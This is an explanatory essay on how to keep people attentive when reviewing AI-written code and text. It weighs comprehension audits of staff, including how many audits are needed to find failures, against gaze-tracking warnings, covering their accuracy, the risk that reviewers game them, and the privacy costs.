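AI developers face the problem of review on a larger scale. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper proposes that independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it, and then question the staff responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Staff could use AI tools to find and display material but not to generate answers. At least one of them would have to understand each important aspect of the work. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until it had fixed the problem.

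The auditors would check only a sample of the work. If a share *f* of it would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Seventeen audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if the failure rate is 25%. If the rate is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors always recognise poor understanding. If they missed it half the time, they would need about 35 audits at the 25% rate.

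Auditing whether staff understand AI-written work is still a proposal, and no trial has shown that it helps people catch more errors. Some kinds of checking require that understanding, but it can't replace the checking itself. Someone could explain a program's design well and still miss that it ignores refunds. Audits would also have only a small direct effect on errors, because most work would never be audited.

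Audits could have a larger effect only if people checked more carefully in case an auditor questioned them. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996), in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. A fair trial would randomly assign some teams to be audited, plant errors in every team's AI-written code and compare the catch rates. It should also record how long staff spent preparing for audits, since they might otherwise have spent that time reviewing code.

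### Warnings based on gaze

Software could also monitor how people review text and warn them when they seem to have skipped something. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) suggests detecting over-reliance in real time from how long people scrutinise an answer, how quickly they accept it, or bodily signals, but leaves this to future work. *RelEYEance* (2025) uses eye tracking to detect when people skip verification in a monitoring task.

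Monitoring tasks are easier for such a system than text is. If the information a person should check is always in the same panel, a lack of fixations there clearly shows that they haven't checked it. For a written draft, the system would have to know which claims need checking and where the evidence is. A lawyer might look up a case on another screen, and a doctor might already know the right dose, so neither would have to look at a source beside the draft.

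Ordinary eye trackers have limited accuracy, so a warning that someone has skipped a whole paragraph is much more realistic than one that they have overlooked a wrong digit.

The most doubtful requirement is that gaze predicts missed errors. It predicted them poorly in the programming study and when people judged claims with AI advice. A gaze warning could therefore flag text that nobody has read, but probably not text that someone has read without noticing the error.

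In an invented example, a reviewer reads 900 of 1,000 paragraphs and skips 100. The system flags 90% of the skipped paragraphs and 10% of the others, which makes 90 correct warnings and 90 false ones. If 3% of paragraphs contain an error, the 90 skipped paragraphs it flags contain about three. Reading all 180 flagged paragraphs at 24 seconds each would take 72 minutes, and a reviewer who catches 40% of errors would find about one of those three. This could be worthwhile for a legal filing but not for routine email.

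People could also learn to stop the warnings by moving their eyes over every paragraph without paying attention to it, much as Bainbridge's operators could copy down instrument readings without taking them in. The recording would then make it look as if they had read carefully, which might be worse than having no recording.

Employees would also give up a lot of privacy. Detecting skipped paragraphs requires only a record of whether someone looked at them, but gaze data can reveal much more. Researchers have used it to estimate people's mental load and confidence, predict which of two texts they prefer and identify which question they are trying to answer. An employer with months of recordings could look for signs that someone was struggling or losing interest in the job, and staff might have little freedom to refuse the tracking.

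An employer could reduce the risk by processing gaze data on the reviewer's own computer, deleting the recording immediately and showing warnings only to the reviewer. Managers would then have no recordings to use in ranking or disciplining staff, though staff would have to trust that the system worked as promised.

A timer is much less intrusive than gaze tracking and would flag the most obvious cases, in which someone approves a long draft within seconds. Gaze tracking would justify the extra intrusion only if it helped reviewers catch substantially more errors than a timer does. Researchers could test this by having reviewers use each system on drafts with the same planted errors.
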